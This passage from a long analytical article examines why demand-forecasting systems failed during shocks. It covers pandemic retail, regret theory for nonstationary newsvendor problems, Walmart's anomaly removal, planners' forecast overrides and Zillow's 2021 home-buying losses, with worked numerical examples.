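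The article also cites Rael Cline, head of Nozzle, a consultancy for businesses that sell on Amazon. He observed that Amazon's software seemed to have started favouring sellers who handled their own deliveries, which would ease the load on Amazon's warehouses. Cline was inferring this from outside the company, but it is better established that Amazon struggled. Gizmodo Australia reports that toilet paper and bottled water ran short in March and that one- and two-day deliveries were delayed by several days. Shortages alone don't show that a forecast was at fault, since limits on suppliers and warehouses could also have caused them.

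Heaven also interviewed David Excell, founder of Featurespace, whose software detects card fraud by looking for unusual purchases. Excell said the software had worked fairly well, because people had mostly cut back to a smaller set of their old habits. Staff had to intervene only when purchases of garden equipment and power tools surged. The same shock can therefore push one model's inputs far outside their usual range while leaving another's within it.

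### How much past data to use

A simple moving average illustrates the choice that Instacart's engineers faced, because averaging over more days reduces noise but slows the response to a change in demand. Suppose daily demand varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging n days reduces this noise to 20/√n. If the mean then jumps by 100, an n-day average needs n days to catch up, and after k days it is still too low by 100 × (1 − k/n).

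| Days averaged | Noise in the forecast | Too low after 4 days | Too low after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 43 | 0 |
| 14 | 5.3 | 71 | 0 |
| 28 | 3.8 | 86 | 50 |

The 28-day average is the most accurate of the four while demand is steady and by far the least accurate after the jump. The 4-day average catches up quickly, but its noise of 10 is permanent, so the retailer continually has to hold extra safety stock or lose sales.

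The best window depends on how often such jumps occur. The total error from noise and delay is lowest with a window of about 15 days if there is one jump a year, and about three days if there is one a month. A retailer in March 2020 could not know how often jumps would occur.

*How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* describes a later three-part Instacart model that avoids relying on a single window of past data. The first part estimates how often shoppers normally find an item, using 7 to 180 days of data. A week in one store may provide enough observations for organic bananas, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of data from across the country. The second part measures how far the rate over a recent period, from half a day to 30 days, has departed from that norm. The third uses the latest report from the store and the usual time to restock.

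The new model did better in a live experiment, but Instacart does not publish separate results for its performance during a shock. Only about 1% of items have reports recent enough for the model's real-time component to use, so a sudden shortage of an unpopular product can still go unnoticed for some time.

### What tracking a changing demand must cost

Operations researchers have calculated the best that any method of this kind can do. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor* (Keskin, Min and Song) and *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (An, Li and colleagues, 2023) study a retailer that solves a new newsvendor problem in each of T periods as mean demand changes. The retailer sees only past demand. Both papers measure its regret against someone who knows the distribution of demand in every period.

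The variation, V, measures how much demand changes. For any chosen set of periods, the change in mean demand from each period to the next is squared, and the squares are added up. V is the largest total that any choice of periods gives. A rise of 100 units gives a V of 10,000, whether it happens overnight or over ten weeks. If demand then returns to its old level, V is 20,000.

Suppose the retailer averages the last n periods. The trade-off in the table then becomes a formula, leaving out constants:

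- Noise makes each estimate wrong by about 1/√n, so over T periods it costs about T/√n.
- Each change in demand distorts the average for up to n periods. The squares of these errors add up to at most about n × V, so the errors themselves add up to at most about √(T × n × V).

A longer window reduces the regret from noise and increases the regret from delay. The two are equal at a window length of n = √(T/V), where each is T^(3/4) × V^(1/4). If V is four times as large, the best window is half as long and the total regret is about 41% higher.

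An and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than this. They write V as T^v, with v between 0 and 1, so the growth rate becomes T^((3+v)/4). If V stays fixed, the average regret per period shrinks, but the retailer has to operate 16 times as long to halve it. If V grows in proportion to T (v = 1), the average never shrinks, so past sales alone cannot bring the retailer close to the best possible cost.

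Keskin, Min and Song get a better rate, T^((1+v)/2), under the stricter assumptions that demand and orders can take fractional values and the noise always has the same distribution. Under these assumptions, a small error in the order costs very little. In case studies with real data, their policies cut the combined costs of shortage and surplus by more than 20% compared with common methods for perishable stock and nurse staffing.

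Their policy requires V in advance, but An and colleagues found one that reaches their own rate without it. It starts with a long window and compares its estimates with those of shorter windows. When the estimates differ by more than noise can explain, it switches to a shorter window. It never lengthens the window again, so its estimates stay noisier after a shock even if demand settles down.

Relying on forecasts from other sources can work better than relying on past sales, but only when the forecasts are accurate. At one Rossmann drugstore, An and colleagues calculated that a policy that followed such forecasts cost $14,454 and one that ignored them cost $28,303. At another, following them cost $35,600 and ignoring them $23,460. A retailer that knows how variable demand is can get close to the lower cost without knowing how accurate the forecasts are. No policy can guarantee this if the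 retailer knows neither, and retailers know least about both at the start of a shock.

All these results assume that orders arrive immediately, that leftover stock does not carry over, and that the retailer can observe all demand, including lost sales. An and colleagues also assume that demand in one period is independent of demand in the next, and that the retailer has already removed predictable trends and seasonal patterns. Most of these assumptions failed in spring 2020. Unsold toilet paper could be kept for later sale, retailers could not see all the demand they missed when shelves were empty, and households that stockpiled in March needed less in April. The theory also describes how costs grow over many periods, not how much a company loses in one bad month.

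*Learning When to Restart* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions by allowing for censored demand. Its method compares the distribution of recent demand with that of earlier periods and, when the two differ too much, discards the older data and starts again. It performed better than the alternatives on real data that included demand for COVID-19 tests. Its regret grows with √(S × T), where S is the maximum number of changes, so allowing four times as many changes doubles the regret.

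### Why faster retraining may not be enough

DoorDash can call on more couriers the same evening, but a retailer with a lead time sells stock that it ordered under earlier conditions. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026) analyse this difficulty in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times*. When customers wait for stock, their method's regret grows with √T, where T is the operating time, as it would if demand never changed. When lead times and lost sales occur together, the best guarantee they could prove grows with T^(2/3), even if the number of changes is known. Operating 100 times as long then lowers the guaranteed limit on average regret to about 22% of its starting value, instead of 10%. It is not known whether a better method exists.

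The guarantee is weaker because the shop has less information. When demand is censored, the shop already can't see what it would have sold with more stock. With a lead time, it also has to keep a stock target in place for longer before it can judge that target, which makes a change in demand harder to detect.

Even when a system detects a shift perfectly, its response can come too late, as with the two-week peak in the first worked example. If demand instead jumps from 100 to 200 units a day for three weeks, and orders take 14 days to arrive, a system that forecasts from a 4-day average receives its first orders based on a forecast of 200 on about day 18. Those orders help for only the last few days of the jump.

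When the surge ends, the same orders become a surplus. At a forecast of 200 units a day, a base-stock rule with no safety stock aims for 15 days of demand, or 3,000 units on hand and on the way. Once demand falls to 100 a day, the right target is 1,500. Even if the retailer notices the fall on the first day, it has 1,500 units too many, which take 15 days to sell. A 28-day average has reached only 175 when the surge ends, so the initial surplus is smaller, at 1,125 units. But that forecast stays too high for another four weeks, and the surplus takes that long to clear. Fast retraining therefore shortens the problem but makes the initial surplus larger.

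Retraining during a surge can also teach a model a false pattern. Cai found that models trained on pandemic data gave higher forecasts for the same past demand, apparently because they had learned that demand keeps growing. Removing some of the past-demand inputs made the forecasts less accurate. A similar reliance on recent growth is dangerous when a market turns, as Zillow found with its home-buying business in 2021. Deleting the unusual weeks afterwards, as Walmart does with some events, protects later forecasts but does nothing about stock that is already on its way.

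### The tariff shock of 2025

In early 2025, US companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. The rush could have shown whether forecasting and ordering systems had improved since 2020, but no retailer appears to have published measurements of how its system performed during those months.

Some reports come from the companies themselves. In a Deloitte survey of retail buyers, described in EMARKETER's *Retail buyers adjust order strategies amid holiday uncertainty*, 78% used AI tools for buying, but only 28% credited AI with better demand forecasts. The lawnmower maker Toro kept its stock at about pre-pandemic levels despite the tariffs, according to Reuters' *AI-Based Just-in-Time Inventory Helps Businesses Beat Tariffs* (2025). Low stock is a good result only if customers still get what they want, and it may simply reflect a company's decision not to buy ahead.

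The closest measured case is GDPNow, an economic model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that estimates US economic growth in the current quarter from data as they come in. In the last week of February 2025, its estimate for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3% to a contraction of 1.5%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025). A surge in imports, much of it gold, caused the drop. Gold imports, typically $1 billion to $4 billion a month, had risen to almost $34 billion in January.

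The bank introduced a version that excluded gold, but it was still too pessimistic. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025), the new version predicted a contraction of 1.5% for the quarter and the original model predicted 2.7%, while the official first estimate was a contraction of 0.3%. Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, but goods that companies import and store should also be counted as higher inventories, which offsets the subtraction. Both versions predicted that inventories would add 0.3 percentage points to growth, while the official estimate was 2.25. The monthly inventory data had missed many of the stored goods, and government statisticians had corrected for this by hand. The gold problem was easy to fix once someone had identified it, but nothing in the model's inputs indicated that the inventory data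 were incomplete. This example covers one quarter and one economic model, so it shows how buying ahead can distort a forecast but not how retailers' systems performed.

Newer forecasting models are more accurate in ordinary conditions. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes JD.com's latest model, which improved accuracy by 18% to 19% over the company's earlier neural network when the two ran side by side. Staff can describe plans and changing circumstances to the model in ordinary language, which could help in a shock if they recognise the shock early. But the accuracy gains are averages and may not hold in a shock.

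General-purpose models that forecast without training on a company's own data may be more fragile. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on data with artificial disruptions, such as changes to the usual patterns. Three pretrained models, including the TimesFM model that Trip.com's agent corrected, were among the more accurate on clean data, with squared errors below 0.7. On the disrupted data, their average errors exceeded 150, the highest of all 21. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that, on real economic data, such models overshot just after a shock subsided and could remain biased for several quarters. A retailer that relied on those forecasts would order too much stock after a surge in demand had ended.

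## Walmart's removal of unusual events, and planners' overrides

After a spike in sales, a retailer has to decide whether to keep the unusual weeks in its forecasting software's training data. The software may forecast another spike that never comes if they are kept, or miss a real change in what customers want if they are removed. Walmart's software removes some unusual events, and many companies also let planners correct the finished forecast by hand. There is little public evidence on how well Walmart's method works, but a good deal on planners' corrections.

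### What Walmart has disclosed

Before the 2023 holidays, Walmart announced that its inventory software could "forget" unusual events so that they would not affect later stock plans. Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data* gives the example of a once-in-a-lifetime snowstorm in Florida. The company called the feature "patent-pending" and was about to use it over the holidays for the first time. In Retail Brew's *Walmart taps inventory management system to predict demand ahead of holidays*, Parvez Musani, a senior technology executive at Walmart, said he would probably want the data to forget a snowstorm in Arizona, but forecasts should account for one in New York because it is likely to happen again.

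Neither account explains how the software identifies an anomaly or what replaces the deleted sales. The closest patent is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Methods and apparatus for anomaly detections*, which Walmart filed in January 2019. It covers software that groups past sales series by their features, uses the groups to recognise unusual series and sends an alert. The abstract does not mention removing anything from training data. Walmart received this patent in December 2021, so the feature that was still "patent-pending" in 2023 is probably a different invention.

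Walmart has given no figures for the effect of forgetting. BigDATAwire reported in 2019 that the company's own forecasting model was 1.7% more accurate than the competing commercial system, but that comparison took place four years before Walmart announced the feature.

Other software leaves the decision to people. The business software company Workday warns in *FAQ Outlier Detection and Handling* that its forecasting model has no built-in way to distinguish a one-time error from a genuine rare event. Users can mark the dates of a known event so that the model weights them differently. This keeps the event in the data without treating it as ordinary demand, much as Amazon's SPADE does with known peaks.

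### Whether to plan for another storm

Suppose a store usually sells 100 bags of ice melt in the third week of January, but last year a storm raised sales to 500. A model that averages the last two years will forecast 300 for the same week this year. If there is no storm, the store will have 200 bags too many. If the retailer removes the storm's sales from the data, the forecast is 100, which is right for a normal year but 400 too low if another storm comes.

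Demand will be 500 bags if there is a storm and 100 otherwise. Under the newsvendor formula, the store should stock 500 bags when the probability of a storm is greater than 1 minus the critical ratio, and 100 otherwise. That threshold is 25% at a critical ratio of 0.75 and 5% at 0.95.

Musani's distinction follows from this rule. A storm that comes once in 50 years has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year, which is too low to justify the stock at either ratio, while one that comes every third year justifies it at both. A storm that comes once in ten years justifies the stock at 0.95 but not at 0.75, so the decision depends on costs as well as on how often the storm comes. A few years of sales data are little help in estimating that frequency, but weather records usually go back much further.

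### Moving stock before a storm

A retailer that can move stock once a storm appears in the weather forecast doesn't have to guess a year ahead. Walmart reports doing this before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. According to Retail Brew's *Walmart taps ‘AI-driven systems’ to reroute supply ahead of winter storm*, the company put ice melt and water in place several days earlier than it could have without AI. It also sent hundreds of thousands of goods to other distribution centres because the storm threatened their original destinations. Staff could test such changes in advance using a simulation of the company's transport network. An executive at Planalytics, which helps retailers plan for weather, said that sales of items such as heaters, blankets and shovels were rising by 50% to 500%.

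These are Walmart's own claims, and it published no figures for stockouts, lost sales or surplus stock during the storm. Walmart's *Moving Before the Storm* (June 2026) describes the simulations in more detail and stresses that planners still make the decisions, but it gives no results either. Retail Dive reports that Walmart's Canadian business has added an AI agent that compares ten-day weather forecasts with road and ferry closures.

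Software needs sales data from earlier storms to predict what customers will buy before the next one. Removing a storm's sales data from the everyday forecast is therefore safest if a separate storm forecast can still use it. Walmart has not explained whether its two systems work together this way.

Madison (2026), in *Back-to-Back Storms Are Exposing Grocery Forecasting Weakness*, notes that grocery forecasts have typically assumed that demand returns to trend about a week after a storm. If a second storm arrives before that happens, the weeks between them are not a reliable guide to normal demand.

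### A lasting change can look like a one-off

Suppose a store sells 100 units of a product each week and forecasts demand as the mean of the last four weeks' sales. In week 1, demand jumps to 200. The jump may last, perhaps because a nearby competitor has closed, or end after a week. One version of the forecast uses every week of sales. The other leaves out weeks more than 50% above normal, but restores them if there are three in a row.

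| Week | Demand, lasting change | Forecast, keeping | Forecast, removing | Demand, one-off | Forecast, keeping | Forecast, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 125 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 175 | 175 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

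If the jump lasts, the forecasts fall short by a total of 250 units when the store keeps the unusual weeks and 325 when it removes them. If the jump is a one-off, keeping it makes later forecasts too high by a total of 100 units, and removing it avoids this. Without the three-week rule, the software would reject every week at the new level and keep forecasting 100 indefinitely.

As in the first worked example, recent sales alone don't show whether the jump will last, so the software can only estimate the probability that it will. Suppose that one jump in five lasts, and that a temporary jump has a one-in-four chance of continuing each week. The probability of a lasting change is then 20% after one high week, 50% after two and 80% after three. With a two-week lead time, an order placed after the third high week arrives in week 6.

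Someone who knows that the competitor has closed doesn't have to wait for this evidence. Companies let planners override forecasts largely because planners may know such things.

### Planners' corrections at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of these overrides, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Planners were also too optimistic. Their increases were much less likely than their decreases to improve a forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction.

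An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 1,536 products. The three manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed 8% to 14% of its weekly ones. The table covers the roughly 12,900 forecasts that planners changed and gives errors as percentages of actual sales.

| Change | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
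|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean rose, so a minority of very bad changes outweighed many modest improvements. The study exaggerates this somewhat by measuring errors as a percentage of what customers bought. A forecast of 300 when customers buy 100 has an error of 200%, while a forecast of 100 when they buy 300 has an error of only 67%. But increases were also more often in the wrong direction than decreases, and that comparison doesn't depend on the error measure.

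Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' average improvement at 3.6 percentage points. They add that it would have exceeded 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. The 20-point figure appears to average only the forecasts that planners lowered. The table implies an improvement of about nine points when averaged over all the manufacturers' changed forecasts.

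The retailer's results look worse than they were because its planners often set forecasts above expected sales to guard against running out. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but the most extreme demand. They were using judgment to decide how much to stock under uncertain demand, which is known as a newsvendor decision. If the ordering software then adds safety stock, the retailer pays for the same protection twice.

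Fildes and Goodwin attribute the benefit of large changes to the risk planners take in making them. Managers notice when a large change goes wrong, so planners usually make one only when they have good information. Planners often make small changes because they are unsure or want to look busy. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a case study of a UK drug company where managers also changed forecasts because colleagues liked smooth-looking ones.

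Even so, banning small changes may not help. The 2006 paper tested this on later data by cancelling the smaller half of planners' changes. The manufacturers' mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for forecasts that planners had raised, and from 29.8% to 36.0% for those they had lowered. Most of the damage came from large increases, which such a ban would still allow.

### Overrides of newer forecasting software

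The software in that study forecast from past sales alone, and at the retailer it was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales. Planners who knew about a coming promotion therefore had an easy advantage. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a 2013 study in which planners' changes improved promotion forecasts mainly when the model did not account for promotions. Modern systems usually do, and *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail* (2025) found that machine-learning models cope well with promotions and the dip in sales that follows.

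Planners seem to add less to such systems. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million daily AI forecasts at a large European retailer in 2019, with data on discounts and holidays. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large cuts were usually accurate but rare, while large increases were more common and often wrong.

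Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, using about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

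These studies observed changes that planners chose to make, whereas two field experiments controlled which products people could influence. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of planner involvement. The products came from a consumer-goods company that supplies a large Chinese online retailer. Planners took part in all six forecasting steps for some products, two steps for others and none for the rest.

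For established products, planners' full involvement roughly halved the error of 13-week forecasts, from 1.59 to 0.78 in the paper's units. For products less than six months old, it more than doubled the error, from 1.05 to 2.23. Planners therefore did worst where there was little past data, as there is at the start of a shock. In two-week forecasts for established products, they helped most when they took part in only two steps. These results come from a single week in April 2020, during the pandemic, so they may not be typical.

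The other experiment, reported by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, measured profit at a chain of spare-parts shops whose ordering software uses a demand forecast. Letting the company's merchants override that forecast raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The most profitable tenth of products provided about two-thirds of the gain. Overrides reduced profit in three of the less profitable tenths.

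Overrides were especially useful for products whose sales were growing. They reduced the mean squared error of forecasts for these products from 5.98 to 2.35 in the paper's units, but barely changed it for established products. Growth is the kind of lasting change that shows up slowly in past sales. Growing products made up only 3% of the 17,476 in the experiment.

### When a planner's knowledge is enough

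Knowing something useful doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Kesavan and colleagues show this by splitting the error in two. Let ε be the software's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the planner's change. Leaving aside any consistent bias, the spread of the final error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The term var(η) is the noise that the planner's changes add. The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the planner tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the spread only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ × var(η). At the spare-parts chain, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. If the covariance had been −1,000, the planner's changes would still have reflected information the software lacked, but they would have made the forecasts worse.

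A planner's knowledge is most likely to pass this test when it concerns a specific event missing from the software's inputs. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) suggest examples such as a strike at a supplier, a weather event or a competitor's supply problems. Weather doesn't qualify if the software already receives weather forecasts, as Walmart's does. A feeling that sales look too low doesn't qualify either, since the software has the same sales data.

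Planners also react to the software's mistakes. McKinley and colleagues studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing an older forecasting model with an AI system. They found that planners made larger changes to the AI forecasts than to the older ones, and reacted more strongly when the AI performed poorly. Overrides are therefore likely to increase during a shock, when the software's errors are large and obvious, whether or not planners know what will happen next.

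Planners usually prepare for a peak by raising a forecast, and they make their worst mistakes when raising forecasts. One remedy is to keep the direction of their change but reduce its size. When Fildes and colleagues halved every increase in their 2006 test, the mean error on those forecasts fell from 47.7% to 38.5% for the retailer and from 42.5% to 38.1% for the manufacturers. However, halving the decreases raised the manufacturers' error on the lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%.

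## Zillow's home-buying losses in 2021

From 2018 to 2021 the US property website Zillow bought houses, repaired them and resold them, at prices based on its own forecasts. In 2021 it paid more for thousands of homes than it expected to get back, and it closed the business, Zillow Offers, that November. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for the year records $407.9 million of write-downs on homes, a pre-tax loss of $881 million in the division that owned them, and plans to cut about 25% of the company's workforce. Investors suing Zillow allege that managers raised offers above the pricing algorithm's estimates, much as planners raise sales forecasts, though the case is often cited as a failure of the algorithm.

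### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow was an iBuyer, a company that makes homeowners quick, algorithm-based offers. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' lawsuit, describes the process. A pricing specialist adjusted the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's current value. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made an offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, repaired it and put it on the open market. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas, without a specialist.

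Zillow wanted to earn fees for a convenient sale rather than bet on house prices. In a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, it told shareholders that it aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It planned to stay within 2% of breaking even per home, on average. To do this, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, as chief executive Rich Barton explained when Zillow (2021) discussed the closure with investors. The months between purchase and resale worked like a lead time, because Zillow committed to a price long before it learned what the home would sell for.

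The Zestimate's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well Zillow could forecast home prices. Zillow's annual report gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Those figures apply to estimates of current value, not forecasts, and a median error doesn't show whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

### From profit to closure in two quarters

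In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. Zillow therefore resold homes for more than it had planned, and in the second quarter it made an average of 5.76% on each one before interest. This was well outside its 2% target, but in its favour. The same error made its offers less attractive to owners, and the investors allege that Zillow was missing its purchase targets.

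Zillow decided to grow faster. It bought about 3,800 homes in the second quarter of 2021, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, according to company disclosures reported by Michigan Public (2021). The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021, according to its third-quarter accounts (Zillow, 2021).

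Home prices kept rising over the summer, but growth slowed sharply and fell below what Zillow had allowed for in its offers. On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, and on 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business. Zillow (2021) reported a $304 million write-down on its homes and predicted further losses of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

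Those further losses were smaller than expected because homes resold for more than Zillow had predicted in the autumn. Write-downs in the fourth quarter came to $93 million (Zillow, 2022). Zillow's price estimates had thus been too low in the spring, too high in the summer and too low again in the autumn. The company still lost an average of $24,738, or 6.19%, on each of the 8,353 homes it sold that quarter. That percentage result was about 12 points worse than six months earlier.

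Write-downs made up slightly less than half of the division's $881 million loss in 2021. The division had also lost $320 million in 2020, when such write-downs were negligible, so better forecasts alone would probably not have made it profitable.

### Why thousands of errors did not cancel out

Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and its value has been rising by $6,000 a month. A model that extrapolates this trend predicts a resale price of $436,000 in six months. If growth slows to $2,000 a month, the home sells for $412,000. The forecast is $24,000 too high, or 6% of the home's initial value, even though prices never fell.

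If a company makes the same mistake on 7,000 homes, it loses $168 million relative to its plan. As with a retailer's products at Christmas, the errors don't average out across a larger number of homes, because the slowdown affects every home.

Errors particular to one home, such as an unnoticed leak, largely cancel out across many homes. Suppose these errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $28,000, or 7% of the home's value. Over 7,000 homes, their total would typically be about √7,000 × $28,000, or $2.3 million, which is $335 a home. A model can therefore be quite inaccurate on individual homes at little cost to the company, while a smaller error about the direction of the market, which affects every home, can cause far larger losses.

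The same 6-point error would cost Zillow more if it owned more homes at once. Its long-term target was to buy 5,000 homes a month. If it held each one for six months, it would own 30,000 at a time, and the error would cost $720 million. Barton told investors that the business needed to be much larger to make steady profits, but that at that size it could at some point put the whole company at risk.

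### The model's error and the managers' additions

Zillow's explanation amounts to concept drift, because rapid price growth was followed by more rapid growth in the spring but by a slowdown by late summer. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors that the company's forecasting had first failed to keep up with rising prices and had then missed the slowdown. When an analyst asked whether the cause was over-optimistic forecasts or a real swing in house prices, the company attributed it to forecasting.

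In June 2021, Zillow had also updated the Zestimate to react more quickly to market trends. Like the shorter data windows that some companies adopted in the pandemic, this would help a model catch up with a rise but could also make it follow a temporary one. No public evidence shows how much the update affected Zillow's offers.

The investors instead allege that Zillow, having fallen behind its competitors, started a programme called Project Ketchup that added "overlays" to the prices its algorithm and specialists had set. The overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August 2021. A later order in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), puts the alleged increases at up to 7%.

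An increase of 4% to 8% on a $400,000 home is $16,000 to $32,000, a range that includes the average fourth-quarter loss of $24,738. If the allegation is right, the overlays alone could account for the loss on a typical home. But it is not known how many of the homes sold that quarter had an overlay, and some owners would have refused a lower offer.

The two explanations also overlap. According to the complaint, Zillow had concluded that its models were underestimating price growth, so an overlay could have started as a reasonable correction and become an error when growth slowed. The table continues the invented example, with all prices in thousands of dollars. It leaves out the costs and fees that the company would subtract from the expected resale price to set its offer.

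| Situation | Model's forecast | Managers' addition | Expected resale price | Actual resale price | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 412 | 24 | 436 | 436 | 0 |
| Slower growth, addition kept | 412 | 24 | 436 | 412 | 24 |
| Slower growth, model has caught up with the old trend, no addition | 436 | 0 | 436 | 412 | 24 |
| Slower growth, model has caught up, addition kept | 436 | 24 | 460 | 412 | 48 |

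Managers cause the whole error in the second row, and the model causes it in the third. The company pays the same price and loses the same amount in both cases, so no one can identify the cause from purchase and resale prices alone. Identifying it would require the model's original estimate for each home and the amount that managers added, and Zillow has not published either.

A trial may make some of those records public. It is due to begin in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The allegations rely partly on former employees. The judge had to assume they were true when he let most of the case proceed in 2022, so his order doesn't establish that they are accurate. Zillow's annual report describes the overpayments as unintentional. Zillow's lawyers argued on appeal that the company's difficulties with pricing were already public, according to Bloomberg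 Law's *Zillow's Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court*.

### The repair backlog

When Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes in October, it blamed a shortage of capacity to renovate them. It did have a backlog, and third-quarter revenue from homes was $1.2 billion instead of the $1.45 billion Zillow had forecast, mainly because it couldn't repair and resell them fast enough.

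A delay adds interest, taxes and upkeep, and leaves the company exposed to the market for longer. But it doesn't necessarily lower the resale price. In the example, the home still gains $2,000 a month after growth slows, so waiting loses money only if the monthly costs exceed that.

Delays probably did less damage to Zillow than overpaying for homes. In 2021 its home-buying division spent $62.3 million on holding costs and $63.8 million on interest. The total, about $126 million, is less than a third of the write-downs, and Zillow would have paid part of it without any backlog. The holding costs cover homes already listed for sale, so they may leave out some of the expense of homes awaiting repairs.

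Overpaying may also have contributed to the backlog. The investors allege that Zillow tried to recover the money by asking contractors to renovate more homes for less, and that contractors began to turn down the work.

### Which owners accepted

Owners know things about their homes that aren't in a pricing model's data, so a company that makes offers based on the model faces what economists call adverse selection. Suppose two houses look identical in the data and the model values both at $400,000. One has a new kitchen and is worth $420,000, while the other has damp and is worth $380,000. If the company offers $400,000 for each, the first owner refuses and the second accepts. The model's average error over the two houses is zero, but the company has overpaid by $20,000 for the only one it bought.

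The effect can be large when few owners accept. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. If an iBuyer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%, and only the tenth of owners with the most generous offers accept, the company overpays by an average of 8.8%. This is an extreme case, because many owners accept a low offer to sell quickly, and an iBuyer can lower all its offers to compensate. But it shows why testing the model on all homes can miss serious overpayment on the homes a company buys.

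Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that iBuyers tended to operate where homes sell quickly and automated valuations are accurate. They argue that a fast offer leaves too little time to learn what the data omit, and that adverse selection worsens where homes are harder to sell. Their data run from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, so they support the general mechanism but don't measure its effect on Zillow's 2021 purchases. In *iBuyer vs Agent*, Zhang, Lu and Gui use a game-theory model to study a related weakness, iBuyers' reliance on owners' descriptions of their homes. Their model doesn't measure Zillow's losses either.

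Adverse selection alone doesn't explain the timing, because Zillow also faced it in the second quarter, when it made money on the average home. But it could have magnified the shared forecast error, because owners respond to the general level of offers as well as to errors on their own homes. Suppose a company's offers are 3% too low for one quarter and 3% too high for the next. Its average error over time is zero, but if it buys 3,000 homes in the first quarter and 9,000 in the second, it overpays by an average of 1.5% across all 12,000. A retailer's forecasting error doesn't cause it to receive extra stock this way. Zillow's purchases rose about two and a half times in the quarter when its offers were too high, although it was also trying to buy more.

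### Opendoor in the same market

Zillow's larger competitor Opendoor also relied on pricing algorithms and was growing quickly, so it should have had similar losses if such algorithms could not cope with the 2021 market. The table uses the companies' accounts to compare Zillow's home-buying division with Opendoor in the third quarter of 2021. Opendoor's results come from Opendoor (2021), and the data on its unsold homes come from Opendoor (2021).

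| Third quarter of 2021 | Zillow | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 5,988 |
| Value of unsold homes | $3.76 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Gross profit | −$237 million | $202 million |
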